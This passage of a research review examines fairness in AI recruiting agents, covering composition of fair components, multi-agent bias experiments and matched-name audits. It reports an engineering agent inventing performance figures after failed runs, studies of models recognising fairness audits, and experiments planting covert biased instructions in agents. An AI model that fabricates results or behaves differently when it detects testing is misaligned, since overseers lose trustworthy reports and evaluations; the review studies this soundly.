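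The reply counts against the claim that the metrics always conflict too much to be useful, and it contradicts a remark by Anthis and colleagues that real systems cannot satisfy several metrics together "even to an approximation". But Anthis and colleagues mainly argue that even a single metric is intractable for a general-purpose model, and allowing a tolerance doesn't help when there is no population to measure the metric on. Bell and colleagues also assume yes-or-no decisions and known base rates, but the logistics firm doesn't know how many of the 340 people could do the job.

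### An agent with one job

A better reply to Anthis and colleagues is that employers can confine an agent to one task. This is my comparison of what the frameworks would then have to work with:

| What the frameworks need | General office assistant | Recruiting agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A defined population | No | Yes, once the firm decides whom to count |
| A decision about each person | Only in some uses | Yes |
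| A settled list of sensitive attributes | No | Largely, from employment law |
| Each person's group | Rarely | Only if someone collects or estimates it |
| Each person's true outcome | Rarely | Only for the person hired |
| A model unaware of the attributes | No | No |

Confining an agent to a specific task makes it possible to apply demographic parity again, provided that the firm can get data on groups. It also fits the recommendation to evaluate models in context. Equalised odds would still need some independent judgement of who was qualified, and fairness through unawareness still can't be achieved because the agent runs on the same general-purpose model.

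A system with one task can still be used in many contexts. A vendor may sell the same recruiting agent to thousands of employers, and a test on warehouse jobs in Rotterdam is weak evidence of how the agent will perform on nursing jobs in Lisbon. Each employer, or at least each type of job and place, would need its own test, and a small firm that hires one manager a year will never have enough data to run one.

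Confining the agent does little to answer the objections of Selbst, Wang and their colleagues. The firm's managers still choose among the six people the agent shortlists, and possibly nobody has checked whether its rankings predict who will manage well.

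## Whether fair components make a fair system

A firm that hires too rarely to test its own agent might rely on tests by other companies. The developer of the language model and the vendors of the search tool and the document checker may each have a certificate of low bias. The firm can learn something about its agent from these certificates only if fair components remain fair when combined. Researchers have developed a mathematical theory of when they do, and since 2025 have run experiments on teams of language models.

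### Two fair checks and three nearly fair stages

Suppose the warehouse agent applies two checks before it offers an interview. One tool verifies safety certificates and the other rates work histories. The vendors tested both tools on the same 100 people from each group, and each tool passed 50 from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass the certificate check | 50 | 50 |
| Pass the history check | 50 | 50 |
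| Pass both | 50 | 25 |
| Pass at least one | 50 | 75 |

In group A the same 50 people pass both checks, perhaps because both tools draw on the same employment records. In group B the two results are independent, so only half of the people who pass one check also pass the other. An agent that requires both checks interviews 50 people from group A and 25 from group B, although each tool has perfect demographic parity. If the agent accepted either check, it would interview 50 people from group A and 75 from group B. The certificates don't include the overlap, which could be anything from 0 to 50 people in each group. If all 200 people are qualified, the two groups' true positive rates are also equal for each tool but unequal for the agent.

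An auditor could catch this by measuring the history check only on people who had passed the certificate check. The history check passes 100% of these people in group A and 50% in group B. If the groups have equal pass rates at every stage, measured among the people who reach it, they also have equal pass rates overall, because the overall rate is the product of the stage rates. But a vendor that tests its tool in isolation doesn't know who will reach it.

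Small gaps also multiply across stages. Suppose 8,000 people from each group enter a three-stage search, and every stage passes 50% of the people it receives from group A and 45% of those from group B, a selection ratio of 0.9.

| | Group A left | Group B left | Ratio so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After stage 1 | 4,000 | 3,600 | 0.9 |
| After stage 2 | 2,000 | 1,620 | 0.81 |
| After stage 3 | 1,000 | 729 | 0.729 |

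Each stage satisfies the four-fifths guideline, but the search as a whole fails it. For n equally biased stages to keep the overall ratio at or above 0.8, each needs a ratio of at least 0.8 to the power 1/n, which is 0.928 for three stages and 0.978 for ten. A gap of about 2% is too small to detect in most employers' data, so an agent that narrows the field in ten steps could fail the guideline without any step looking suspicious.

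Gaps can cancel out too. A stage with a ratio of 0.8 followed by one with 1.25 gives an overall ratio of exactly 1, so a biased component doesn't prove that the system is biased. But the people in group B whom the first stage wrongly rejected are still harmed, because the second stage only helps others in their group.

### What Dwork and Ilvento proved

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, started the general theory. They mainly use individual fairness. For each task, a distance D(u, v) between 0 and 1 measures how different two people are, and their chances of a good outcome may differ by no more than this distance:

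|p_u − p_v| ≤ D(u, v)

They assume that someone has supplied the right distances, which is a large assumption in hiring. They then ask what happens when several classifiers that each obey the rule work together.

The simplest case is two identical checks. If a person has to pass both, the gap between u and v becomes

p_u² − p_v² = (p_u − p_v)(p_u + p_v)

and if passing either is enough, it becomes

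(p_u − p_v)(2 − p_u − p_v)

So the original gap grows under "both" when the two people's chances add up to more than 1, and under "either" when they add up to less than 1. Two candidates with chances of 0.9 and 0.5 are 0.4 apart on one check but 0.56 apart when they must pass two (0.81 against 0.25). In one of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, applicants with chances of 0.5 and 0.01 at each of two colleges have chances of 0.75 and about 0.02 of getting into at least one, so the gap grows from 0.49 to 0.73. If the original gap was the largest that D allowed, the combination is unfair. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for almost any task there are fair classifiers that become unfair when combined like this, even if everybody faces the same ones.

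Fairness is preserved under "either" if everyone has at least an even chance at each classifier. By the same algebra, it is preserved under "both" if nobody has more than an even chance. Recruitment is usually selective enough to meet this second condition, but that only keeps the difference between two people's chances from growing. If their chances are 0.2 and 0.1 at each check, requiring them to pass both leaves them with 0.04 and 0.01. The difference falls from 0.1 to 0.03, but the ratio rises from 2 to 4. An auditor who reports differences and one who reports ratios could therefore disagree about whether adding a check made the agent fairer.

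Fair components can also produce an unfair system when their tasks compete for the same person. Suppose the firm's agent is recruiting a forklift driver and a manager, messages each person about at most one job, and gives the driver's job priority. Two people are equally suited to managing, and each would have a 0.5 chance of a message about that job if it were the only one. One has a forklift licence and a 0.8 chance of being messaged about the driver's job, and the other has a 0.1 chance. Their chances of hearing about the manager's job are now 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Dwork and Ilvento show that no rule for settling such conflicts keeps the system fair for every pair of fair classifiers. They propose picking one of the jobs at random for each person and running only that job's classifier. If both jobs are equally likely to be picked, each person would have a 0.25 chance of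 hearing about the manager's job, but the agent would send fewer messages overall.

Limiting the number of places has a similar effect. If the agent considers replies as they come in and stops after six interviews, people who hear about the job early have an advantage, however fairly the agent judges each reply. It can avoid this by waiting until the deadline, shuffling the replies and applying a fair check to each in turn until the places are full (or taking the last few people if too few have passed). But if the agent has to decide on the spot, doesn't know how many replies will come, and can't rule out an unfavourable order, no method is fair.

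A system also stays fair if its later steps use only the output of a fair first step. For example, an agent could label each candidate "strong", "medium" or "weak" and use only that label to decide whom to invite. The agents described so far don't work like this, because the scaffold usually keeps the CV and emails in the model's context.

Most of these results carry over to group metrics, which have further problems. Suppose everyone in one group has a 0.75 chance of acceptance, while half of the other group has a chance of 1 and half has 0.5. Both groups average 75%. If everyone gets two attempts, the rates become 93.75% and 87.5%, so the groups are no longer equal even though individuals' chances are closer together than before. In advertising, group parity can be restored without helping the people who were left out. If companies selling household goods outbid a recruiter for the attention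 of new mothers, the recruiter may bid more for women in general. This restores parity between men and women by reaching more women without small children, but mothers still don't see the job. A group metric for the whole system is therefore necessary, but someone also has to check which members of each group benefit.

### Twenty teams of models on income and credit

Experiments are needed to find out how often the problems identified in theory occur. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, tested teams of three different language models drawn from a pool of ten. They built 12 teams to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, using the Adult Income data, and 8 to predict whether a customer is a high credit risk, using the German Credit data. The models discussed each case until they agreed or had completed five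 rounds. In one format, every model saw all the others' answers from the start, and in the other, each wrote an independent draft first. They then compared each team's gap between men and women with the gap for each member working alone.

Three of the income teams show how much the results varied. The figures are the difference in accuracy between men and women:

| Members' gaps when alone | Team, shared discussion | Team, independent drafts first |
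| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.077 |
| 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.099 |

The team in the top row was more biased than any of its members, and the team in the middle row was less biased than any of its members. In the bottom row, discussion reduced the team's bias to that of its least biased member in one format and left it between the members' levels in the other.

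Across all the comparisons, discussion usually helped a little. The accuracy gap fell by a median of 3% on the income data and 8% on the credit data, and most other metrics also improved. However, the gap in precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) grew by a median of 6% and 10%, respectively. The worst declines in fairness were much larger than the typical improvement. In the worst 5% of comparisons, the accuracy gap grew by at least 38% on income and 45% on credit. In the worst 1%, the precision gap on income became more than ten times as large.

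I would put less weight on the extreme figures than Madigan and colleagues do. The figures are proportional changes, so a gap that grows from 0.002 to 0.02 counts as a tenfold increase. The income test also used only 488 people. If about a third of them were women, as in the full dataset, changing three predictions about women would be enough to move the gap from 0.115 to 0.133. The conclusion that nobody could have predicted a team's bias from its members' bias is safer, although some of that unpredictability may be noise.

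### A gap that passes through clinical teams

*Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) isolated bias more cleanly by taking 120 real emergency cases and creating versions of each that differed only in one word giving the patient's race. Teams of five agents, all running on the same model, assigned each patient a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The agents answered independently, discussed the case for two rounds and passed their answers to a final step that made the decision. The researchers tested five models and four arrangements for what each agent could read during the discussion: everybody's answers, those of two neighbours in a ring, those of one predecessor in a chain, or answers routed through a central agent.

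In all 20 combinations, the final decisions gave the Black version of a patient more urgent care on average than the White version, by 0.019 to 0.069 of a triage level. Discussion narrowed this gap in some combinations and widened it in others, leaving it at between 45% and 194% of the gap in the agents' independent answers. Wang and colleagues emphasise that, for every model, the gap held steady or grew in at least one arrangement. But averaged over the 20 combinations, the gap was 0.044 both before and after discussion.

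The gap is modest, as if about four patients in 100 had moved up one level. Emergency departments have limited capacity, so more urgent care for some patients is not purely a benefit, and these patients differed only in the word for their race. Accuracy against the recorded triage levels was almost the same for both versions, so an audit of accuracy gaps, the measure in the table on income teams, would have found very little.

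The researchers tried three ways of removing the gap that mostly failed:

- They told the final step to ignore race and other non-clinical attributes. The gap moved by no more than about 0.02, in either direction.
- They gave the final step a version of the case without the word for race. The result was about the same.
- They warned every agent about stereotypes and asked it to correct for them. The gap grew in 17 of the 20 combinations.

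One case shows why changing the final step did so little. A 47-year-old man had a fever two days after a procedure. All five agents put the White version at level 3. For the Black version, three agents chose level 2 and two chose level 3. After one round of discussion, those two switched to level 2, and the final step adopted the unanimous answer. The patient's race had already affected the levels the agents chose, so hiding the word at that point made no difference. The discussion had also removed the only disagreement that might have warned a reader. In a separate run that asked agents for written reasons, 1,983 reasons were for decisions that differed between versions, and none of them mentioned race.

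The intervention that worked was removing the word for race from the text before any agent received it. This made the gap zero by construction and hardly changed accuracy. Wang and colleagues also gave each of the five agents a different version of the same patient. When all five could read one another's answers, the gap between the agent that saw the Black version and the one that saw the White version shrank by 67% to 94%. But this gap is within the team, which makes only one decision per patient. In the chain, where the agents' views never fully mixed, the same gap grew in three of the five models.

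A recruiter can't copy the simple fix as easily, because deleting one word from a CV doesn't hide a person's group. Still, the result suggests that a firm should remove whatever signs of group it can before the agent's first search, since hiding names from the manager who approves the shortlist may come too late.

### When interaction amplifies a bias and when it suppresses it

The bias in the clinical teams was already in the models. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, May 2026) studied bias that the researchers introduced deliberately. They secretly instructed some agents to favour one sex in borderline cases and measured how far this moved the system's predictions about whether school students would fail. Their score adds the fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate to the rise in the other group's. If the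 instruction lowers girls' predicted failure rate from 30% to 20% and raises boys' from 30% to 35%, the score is 0.15.

One system had an agent that summarised patterns in the data and another that made the predictions. A larger system added a conventional statistical model, which received no biased instructions, and an agent acting as judge. If the language model and the statistical model agreed on pass or fail, the system used the statistical model's estimate. Otherwise, the judge decided.

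This arrangement suppressed bias well when only the predicting agent was biased. When that agent was instructed to favour girls among the mathematics students, the average score across five models was 74% lower than in the system without the statistical model and the judge. The arrangement worked less well when all three agents had the same instruction, because disputed cases then went to a biased judge.

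Wu and colleagues conclude that several biased agents together produce more bias than the sum of their separate effects. Their own numbers for the larger system support this less clearly than the text suggests:

| Model behind the agents | Sum of the three separate effects | All three agents biased |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 0.194 | 0.143 |
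| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 |

The joint effect is nearly double the sum for Gemini 3, slightly above it for GPT-5.4 and below it for the other three. In the two-agent system, even Gemini 3's joint effect was below the sum (0.497 against 0.704). The test set had only about 79 students, so the small differences mean little. One reasonable reading is that an independent component can block a bias that enters in one place, but loses much of its value if the same bias also reaches the component that settles disagreements. Agents that all run on one model have this weakness from the start because they share its biases.

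### Why the studies disagree

Two other studies report worse effects of teamwork. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li, Gao and Wang (2026) gave chains and networks of agents 70 scenarios in which they had to divide their support among three people of different ages, sexes and races. In every arrangement, support became more concentrated as answers passed from agent to agent. In *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave teams of four agents questions that invite a stereotype and whose correct answer is "unknown". The results depended heavily on how the agents interacted. With GPT-4.1-mini on one benchmark, a single agent and cooperating teams both gave stereotype-free answers 93.1% of the time, and competing teams did so 86.5% of the time. When the researchers assigned the agents to the rival social groups in the question and made them compete, the figure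 fell to 26.7%.

| Study | What counts as bias | Effect of the team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | Concentration of support on one of three people | Higher in every arrangement |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Stereotyped answers | From none to severe, depending on the interaction |
| Madigan and colleagues | Gaps between men and women in accuracy and errors | Usually slightly lower, sometimes much higher |
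| Wang and colleagues | Different triage for the same patient | About the same on average |
| Wu and colleagues | Shift caused by a planted instruction | Higher or lower, depending on the model and system |

Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. Li and colleagues' measure rises whenever a team becomes more decisive, even if the team chooses a young woman in one scenario and an old man in the next. They found an overall lean towards younger people, women and Black people in one system, but their main result is about growing confidence. At least one of their prompts also told the first agent to consider age, race and gender, an instruction no employer should give.

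The mix of models in a team may also matter. The clinical teams used five copies of one model, and the bias those copies shared persisted in the final decision. When Wang and colleagues tried a team with one agent from each of the five models, the gap fell from 0.044 before the discussion to 0.017 in the final decision. Madigan's teams were also mixed, and their median change was a small improvement. Li and colleagues, however, found that a team of two different models still amplified concentration, by an amount between those of the two unmixed teams. The result for the mixed clinical team comes from only three runs, so mixing models is promising but unproven.

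### How close the panels are to deployed agents

Most of these teams work like a committee whose members all read the same file and answer the same question. The warehouse agent instead divides its work into searching, writing, checking and ranking, and each step determines what the next one receives. The agents in the experiments didn't search for people to consider, use outside tools or remember earlier cases. Even the simulated hiring committees of Zhao and colleagues worked from CVs that someone had already selected. Wang and colleagues call their systems research probes, and none of these experiments involved agents at work in a real organisation. Several also used models that developers have since replaced.

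Li and colleagues come closest to capturing how real agents read material from outside. They added a single sentence to a visa scenario, saying that young people often produce innovative achievements. The team of agents had previously spread its support evenly, but after the addition the first agent strongly favoured the youngest applicant and the later agents reinforced that choice. This is one example, but a recruiting agent reads thousands of similar sentences on company websites and in references.

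So the experiments give little idea of how large the effect would be in a deployed agent. The arithmetic of composition still applies, because it depends only on who passes which stage. It is probably more relevant to recruitment than the experiments are, because a recruitment agent's steps form a sequence of filters more often than a debate.

### What to test as a whole

An audit should test the whole configured agent, from the pool of people it could have found to the final outcome. The test should cover the model, the instructions, the tools, the order in which the agent uses them, and any manager who approves its choices, since that approval is another stage. Wang and colleagues recommend running the complete system once for each version of the same case and comparing only the final decisions. For the warehouse agent, this would mean changing the profiles before the search begins. An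 auditor who swapped names only on the 38 CVs would miss any bias in the choice of whom to contact.

The firm should also count how many people from each group enter and leave every stage. If the overall ratio shows a problem, these counts show where it starts. They also show whether two opposite gaps cancel each other out.

Tests of single components can still rule products out. If a search tool never returns anyone from group B, no later step can make up for it. Fairness results for a component can also carry over to the whole system in special cases, such as when the rest of the process uses only a fair label. But a good result for the language model doesn't establish that the agent is fair, and a good result for the agent holds only until its configuration changes. Suppose the firm had started with only the certificate check, which passed 50 people from each group, and an end-to-end test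 had found perfect parity. Adding the history check, which also shows parity when tested alone, would halve the number of people from group B who get an interview and leave group A's number unchanged.

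## Whether discrimination can be measured in what agents do

An end-to-end test might show that the warehouse agent interviewed fewer people from group B, but it would not show whether the agent treated them differently because of their group, since the candidates also differ in experience, location and much else. A matched-name audit can show this by submitting cases that are identical except for a name signalling race or gender. If the agent invites Greg Walsh and rejects Jamal Washington on the same CV more often than the reverse, the name affected its decisions.

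The method predates language models. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan made it well known with a field experiment, published in 2004, in which they sent invented CVs to real employers. It suits agents better than most older metrics because it doesn't require knowing the true outcome. Equalised odds can't be calculated without knowing who was qualified, but here the right decision is the same for both names, so nobody needs to know what it is. Audits of this kind are also easy to scale up. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 24,024 pairs of candidates with distinctively black and white names across 6,006 real job postings.

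A matched-name audit detects different treatment of the same case, so it misses neutral rules with unequal effects. If an agent rejects everyone with a gap in employment, the same CV gets the same answer whether the name on it is Greg or Jamal, even if the rule excludes far more people from one group. An employer also needs selection rates to find such rules.

### What a name signals

Names signal more than race and gender. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues measured this for the 30 names in *AgentFairBench*, their test of decisions in hiring, lending and emergency triage. Ten volunteers rated each name with no CV attached. They always identified the intended race, but they also read the black-coded names as lower-class in 56% of ratings, compared with none for the white-coded names. They found the black-coded names less familiar (3.0 on a five-point scale, against 3.95 for the others) and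 assumed in 95% of ratings that people with the Hispanic-coded names were born abroad.

A lower score for Jamal Washington could therefore be a response to class, which US employment discrimination law does not protect. Morla and colleagues accept that their results reflect the combined effect of race, perceived class, familiarity and origin. To isolate race, an auditor would need names that signal different races but match on the other three.

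Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, offer some indirect evidence that models do respond to race. They removed the names and gave each candidate a college affiliation instead, either to a historically black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or to a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). Several models favoured the first kind. Colleges also differ in prestige, so Karvonen and Marks edited the models' internal activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it reads:

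v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is an activation, u is the direction in which average activations differ between texts about black people and texts about white people, and b is the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. After the edit, every candidate has the same value, b, along u. The edit greatly reduced the preference, even though the researchers had found u using separate texts unrelated to colleges. If the models had been responding only to prestige, removing a race direction should have made little difference.

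### Six names on one profile

For *AgentFairBench*, Morla and colleagues wrote 48 profiles without a name, pronoun, age or location: 24 job applicants, 12 loan applicants and 12 emergency patients. They submitted each profile under six names, one for each combination of race or ethnicity (white, black or Hispanic) and gender (male or female). The model had to return a decision and a score.

| Domain | Decision | Score |
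| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring | Advance to an interview? | 0 to 100 |
| Lending | Approve the loan? | Interest tier, 1 to 5 |
| Triage | Escalate for urgent evaluation? | Acuity, 1 to 5 |

The instructions came in five versions. One had the model decide directly, another had it reason step by step first, a third had it simulate a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, and a fourth let it request one more piece of information, such as a reference check. The fifth was a control, as long as the request for reasoning but without asking for any, to separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of a longer prompt.

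There are three main measures. The flip rate is the share of profiles for which the decision changes when a name from one group replaces a name from a baseline group. The score spread is the highest of a profile's six scores minus the lowest, averaged over profiles. The third measure is the gap between groups in how often the model asks for more information.

Every version is a single call to a model. One model writes both sides of the debate, and when it requests a reference check, no tool runs and it decides without the result. The study therefore measures what models decide when given a ready-made profile and does not yet observe action over several steps, so it could not detect an agent that searched harder for Greg's references than for Jamal's.

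The results cover 7,909 decisions, collected in June and August 2026 from four models. Three are from Anthropic (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable), and the fourth is Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with public weights.

### Why six scores spread further than two

Language models often give different scores to the same request when it is repeated. Haiku, the main model in the study, changed its score on about two thirds of repeated calls. An auditor has to know how much of the spread in scores between names comes from this noise. In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues divided the spread across six names by the difference between two identical calls, got about 2.4, and interpreted this as substantial disparity.

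But six numbers usually span a wider range than two, even when they all come from the same distribution. For normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ, two draws are 1.13σ apart on average, while the highest and lowest of six are 2.53σ apart on average. The second gap is 2.25 times the first, so nearly all of the apparent disparity was an artefact. Suppose a model's scores for one CV have a standard deviation of 4 points and names have no effect on them. The scores from two calls will differ by about 4.5 points on average, and the scores for six names will span about 10.1.

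For k draws from any distribution with a finite mean, the expected range is

E[R_k] = ∫ [1 − F(x)^k − (1 − F(x))^k] dx

where F(x) is the chance that one draw is at most x. A value x lies inside the range unless all the draws are at or below it, which has probability F(x)^k, or all are above it, which has probability (1 − F(x))^k. Adding up the remaining probability over all values of x gives the average width.

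| Groups compared | Expected range (in σ) | Ratio to a two-call difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.69 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 1.82 |
| 6 | 2.53 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 2.73 |

Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If a model approves a borderline candidate 10% of the time regardless of name, two calls give different results with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Six calls give mixed results with probability 1 − 0.1⁶ − 0.9⁶ = 0.47, or 2.6 times as often.

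The remedy is to compare the spread of the six scores with the spread that noise alone would produce in six scores. Morla and colleagues calculated this after using repeated identical calls to estimate the noise for each profile. Under the old comparison, the spread appeared to exceed the noise in 32 of 40 combinations of model, domain and instruction. Under the corrected one, it did so in 10, and several of those came from Llama, whose scores vary so little between identical calls that the calculation divides by almost zero.

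Auditors who test many scenarios for disparities can also find some that arise by chance. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 506 everyday scenarios, from ordering lunch to caring for a feverish child, in which GPT-5.4 chose differently when it played people of different races, genders or political views. They measured the gap between the highest and lowest group and tested it against simulated noise for the same number of groups, which avoids the error above. But they tried 804 pairings of an activity with a characteristic, rewrote a scenario up to three times if it showed no significant gap, and did not adjust the significance threshold for the repeated tests. With four attempts at a 5% threshold, a pairing with no real difference has up to a 19% chance of appearing to show one. If none of the 804 pairings had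 a real difference, up to about 150 would still appear to, so most of the 506 are probably genuine. They don't show how common such bias is, as Alexander and colleagues point out, because the method keeps only the scenarios where bias appears.

### A small difference in hiring

A bias can be consistent even if it is too small to widen the spread. If a model takes two points off every white man's score, noise of ten points hides this on any one profile, but the bias still shows in the average across many profiles. To look for such patterns, Morla and colleagues shuffled the six group labels within each profile, recalculated each group's average score, and repeated this 10,000 times. If names don't matter, the real gap between the highest and lowest group averages should be similar to the gaps in the shuffled data.

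Four of the 34 combinations tested this way showed a pattern that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. All four were in hiring, and in each, white men had the lowest average score. The gap between the highest and lowest groups was only 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. One of the four also failed the four-fifths test. When Sonnet decided directly, it advanced white men 50% of the time and black women 64.6% of the time, a ratio of 0.77.

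The direction is the reverse of what this kind of audit was designed to find, and Morla and colleagues say they offer "an instrument and a correction, not a general finding". Their test can show that the groups differ, but not which group differs from the others. Of two other combinations that came close to significance, one placed white men lowest and the other placed black men lowest, with a larger gap than in any of the four cases. Each group had only five names, so particular names could be causing the effect. The volunteers found the white male names harder to pronounce than those of most other groups, although dropping the surname of the hardest one (Geoffrey Schroeder) preserved the direction in three of the four cases.

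The lack of a detected effect in lending and triage is only limited evidence of fairness, because the design could miss smaller effects there. It would detect a large effect (0.8 times the noise) 92% of the time, but would detect an effect of 0.5 times the noise less than half the time. The triage decision also doesn't match real triage well. A clinician who reviewed the profiles objected that triage sets priorities and doesn't turn patients away.

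### More realistic prompts and other audits

*AgentFairBench* gives the model a short profile and no details about the employer. Karvonen and Marks found that adding such details widened the racial gap in interview rates. They told models to act as candidate-screening agents, gave them real CVs with varied names, and added one of four instructions against bias. With nothing else in the prompt, interview rates for black and white candidates differed by less than two percentage points. They then added an employer's name, location and description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model favoured black candidates by 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured them by 6 to 9.

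The gap in the three commercial models disappeared when they had to reason before answering, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all the experiments, gaps reached 12 points and always favoured black candidates and women. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's page caused the gaps, but deleting it barely changed the result. These models are now old, and their successors may behave differently. The logistics firm can't rely on an audit that used someone else's job advert, and the small effects in *AgentFairBench* might be larger in a fuller prompt.

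A much larger study found smaller differences. An, Huang, Lin and Tai (2025) gave models about 361,000 CVs with randomised identities, along with job descriptions and locations. Karvonen and Marks summarise the resulting race and gender gaps as 1–2%. Results also differ between models. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), which used Indian names that signal caste and gender, found 29 significant differences between groups of names in Nvidia's Nemotron and none in the other three models it tested.

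*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) is a large audit of emergency triage. It used records of real visits to a Boston emergency department to create 9,346 pairs of patient descriptions that differed only in gender and first name. Five models made 374,275 assessments. Changing the gender and name changed the triage level in 9.9% of pairs for GPT-4.1-Nano, the least affected model, and in 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super.

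A high flip rate doesn't necessarily mean bias against one group. Nemotron's changes went almost equally in both directions, with the woman getting the less urgent level 0.92 times as often as the man. With DeepSeek-V3.1, she got it 2.15 times as often. A conventional group metric would not have detected DeepSeek's bias, because the model's calibration, measured against actual hospital admissions, differed by only 0.013 between men and women. An auditor could therefore call the same model fair or unfair depending on which of these numbers they reported.

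The result also depends on what the auditor changes. When Young and Matthews changed the patient's stated gender but not the name, DeepSeek still gave women the less urgent level 1.57 times as often as men. Gemini-3-Flash treated men and women equally in that test, although it had disadvantaged women by 1.34 to 1 when both name and gender changed. Removing name, age and gender cut Gemini's flip rate from 11.7% to 0.5%, about what repeating the same request would produce. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compares ten audit methods on ten leading models, and its title suggests that results there also depend on the method.

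### Agents that run their tools

Xu and colleagues examined a working agent, which none of the matched audits above did. It was the chest X-ray agent described earlier, which runs its tools and logs each call. On one dataset, after using its image visualiser, the agent went back to its classifier more often for men than for women. With one underlying model, accuracy differed by only 2.1 percentage points between patients under and over 60, but the equalised-odds gap was 20.8 points (a wide interval, 8.9 to 33.7).

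However, Xu and colleagues could not change a patient's sex and keep the X-ray the same. Men and women in the data may have different illnesses that call for different tools, so differences in the agent's tool use don't establish that it treats them unequally. The hiring audits make a controlled comparison but don't test tool use.

It should be possible to combine the two. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents work in a real browser, partly on replicas of well-known websites where a program could check the result. They kept each task fixed and varied the person who asked for it. An auditor of the warehouse agent could instead keep the firm's instruction fixed and vary the candidates. The audit would need a copy of the professional network with 340 profiles and a working inbox, and the names would have to be reassigned at random before each run.

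Such an audit can be fairly small. Suppose each group has 170 profiles, the agent writes to 60 people per run, and group B's contact rate is 0.8 times group A's. About nine runs would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the same ratio in who gets the six interviews would take about 100 runs, because so few people get one. Producing the replies may be the hardest part, because if another language model writes them, it could give Greg and Jamal different personalities, and the auditor would also be measuring that model's stereotypes.

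### Agents that build the model

An employer could also ask an agent to build it a scoring model from past hiring data. Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026), in *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, tested whether agents that do this kind of work follow instructions about fairness. They asked two such agents, AIDE and Amazon's MLZero, to build a classifier for skin cancer from about 17,000 images, then tested the results on 656 others, balanced between light and dark skin. The instructions became more specific in four steps, with seven runs of each agent per step. For AIDE, Richter and colleagues also read the code it wrote:

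| What the instruction asked for | AIDE programs that tried to improve fairness across skin tones |
| --- | --- |
| A model that classifies skin lesions | 0 of 7 |
| The same, and fairness towards skin tone | 0 of 7 |
| The same, with a minimal accuracy gap between light and dark skin | 3 of 7 |
| The same, with suggested methods | 7 of 7 |

The detailed instructions changed the code but did not make the classifiers fairer. AIDE usually gave more weight to under-represented skin tones during training, but the model often performed close to chance on the darkest skin, which reweighting couldn't fix. Every classifier from either agent also ranked cases worse than a panel of dermatologists, by at least 10 points of AUC. An auditor who only checked whether the code contained a fairness step would have approved all seven programs in the bottom row.

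AIDE also invented performance figures in some of its reports, when a software bug caused runs to finish without successfully executing any program. The study is small, covers one medical task and used models from 2025, such as GPT-4.1, so newer agents may do better. Even so, an employer that asks an agent for a fair model should test the model itself, on data the agent has never seen.

### People missing from the data

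Auditors who work with real records, rather than invented CVs, can't see the people whom an agent never found. This is already a problem when humans search. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined recruitment at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency, where an analyst turns each vacancy into keywords and searches a database of candidates. The agency keeps no record of the keywords. The search misses candidates who have the right experience but described it in different words, and no later statistic includes them.

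Automated matching makes this early stage more important. According to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), commercial hiring systems use language models mainly to score jobs against candidates' profiles before any human contact. An agent has one advantage over the analyst in Barcelona, because its searches are tool calls that the scaffold can save. An auditor could rerun the warehouse search with broader terms and see whom the original query left out. The auditor would still have to estimate which groups those people belong to, and the platform's ranking may have hidden other candidates.

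Missing outcomes limit what an auditor can conclude about the people who were found. A matched audit can show that the agent treated Greg and Jamal differently, but not which decision was the mistake. Young and Matthews could compare triage levels with hospital admissions, but the logistics firm will learn how only one of its 340 candidates performs as a manager.

### Whether models recognise an audit

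A model that recognises a fairness test might behave better during the test than in real use. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) measured how often models recognise such tests. Models received profiles singly or in bundles, then described what they had received. They labelled 89% of the bundles with an open demographic contrast as fairness or bias tests, but only 2% of those with a disguised contrast and none of the single profiles. They also gave this label to 89% of bundles whose profiles differed in an irrelevant attribute, so they may have been reacting to the format more than to race or gender.

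The question format also made a large difference. When the question listed "fairness test" as a possible answer, models chose it for 74% of placebo bundles, which contained no demographic contrast. When they had answered earlier in their own words, they described only 5% of these bundles as fairness tests. An auditor who used the multiple-choice question would greatly overestimate how often models recognise an audit.

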